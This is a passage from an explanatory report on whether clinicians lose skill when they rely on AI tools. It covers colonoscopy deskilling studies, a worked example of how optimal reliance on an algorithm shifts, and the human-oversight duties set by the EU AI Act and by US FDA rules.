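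It may still have a cause other than lost skill. Nobody assigned the endoscopists or the patients at random, and the mix of patients who had a colonoscopy without AI may have changed once AI was available for others. Sánchez also mentions seasonal variation and other trends over time. Three months is a short time for experienced specialists to lose a skill, and some may have been less attentive when the AI was off.

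Beginners may respond differently. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared the later independent work of endoscopists trained with AI and those trained conventionally, and reported better quality measures for the AI-trained group. The study had only six endoscopists, so one talented trainee could account for much of the result. A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, examines both effects in endoscopists with different levels of experience, measuring the share of colonoscopies in which they find a polyp of at least 5 mm.

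If clinicians do lose skill, the right amount of reliance changes too. Suppose the experienced dispatcher from the weighting example stops estimating travel times unaided, and the standard deviation of their errors grows from 3 minutes to 4. If their errors are independent of the algorithm's, the best weight on the algorithm rises from 0.36 to 0.50. The dispatcher should now rely on the algorithm more, but will also be worse at noticing when it is wrong. Someone who looked only at reliance might mistake the increase for a healthy growth of trust.

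### Legal duties

European law depends on people noticing such errors. As Vinas and colleagues summarise it, the EU's AI Act expects people to oversee AI systems in high-risk fields such as healthcare and to accept or reject their output. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include classifying emergency calls, setting priorities for dispatch and triaging emergency patients. Article 13 requires suppliers to provide instructions that state a system's accuracy and known limits. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand those limits, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).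 United States law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. According to Food and Drug Administration guidance, one condition is that clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation for themselves, so that they need not rely mainly on the program. Programs that analyse medical images do not qualify. Neither the two European articles nor the American exemption requires anyone to tell a dispatcher or nurse whether the advice turned out to be right.
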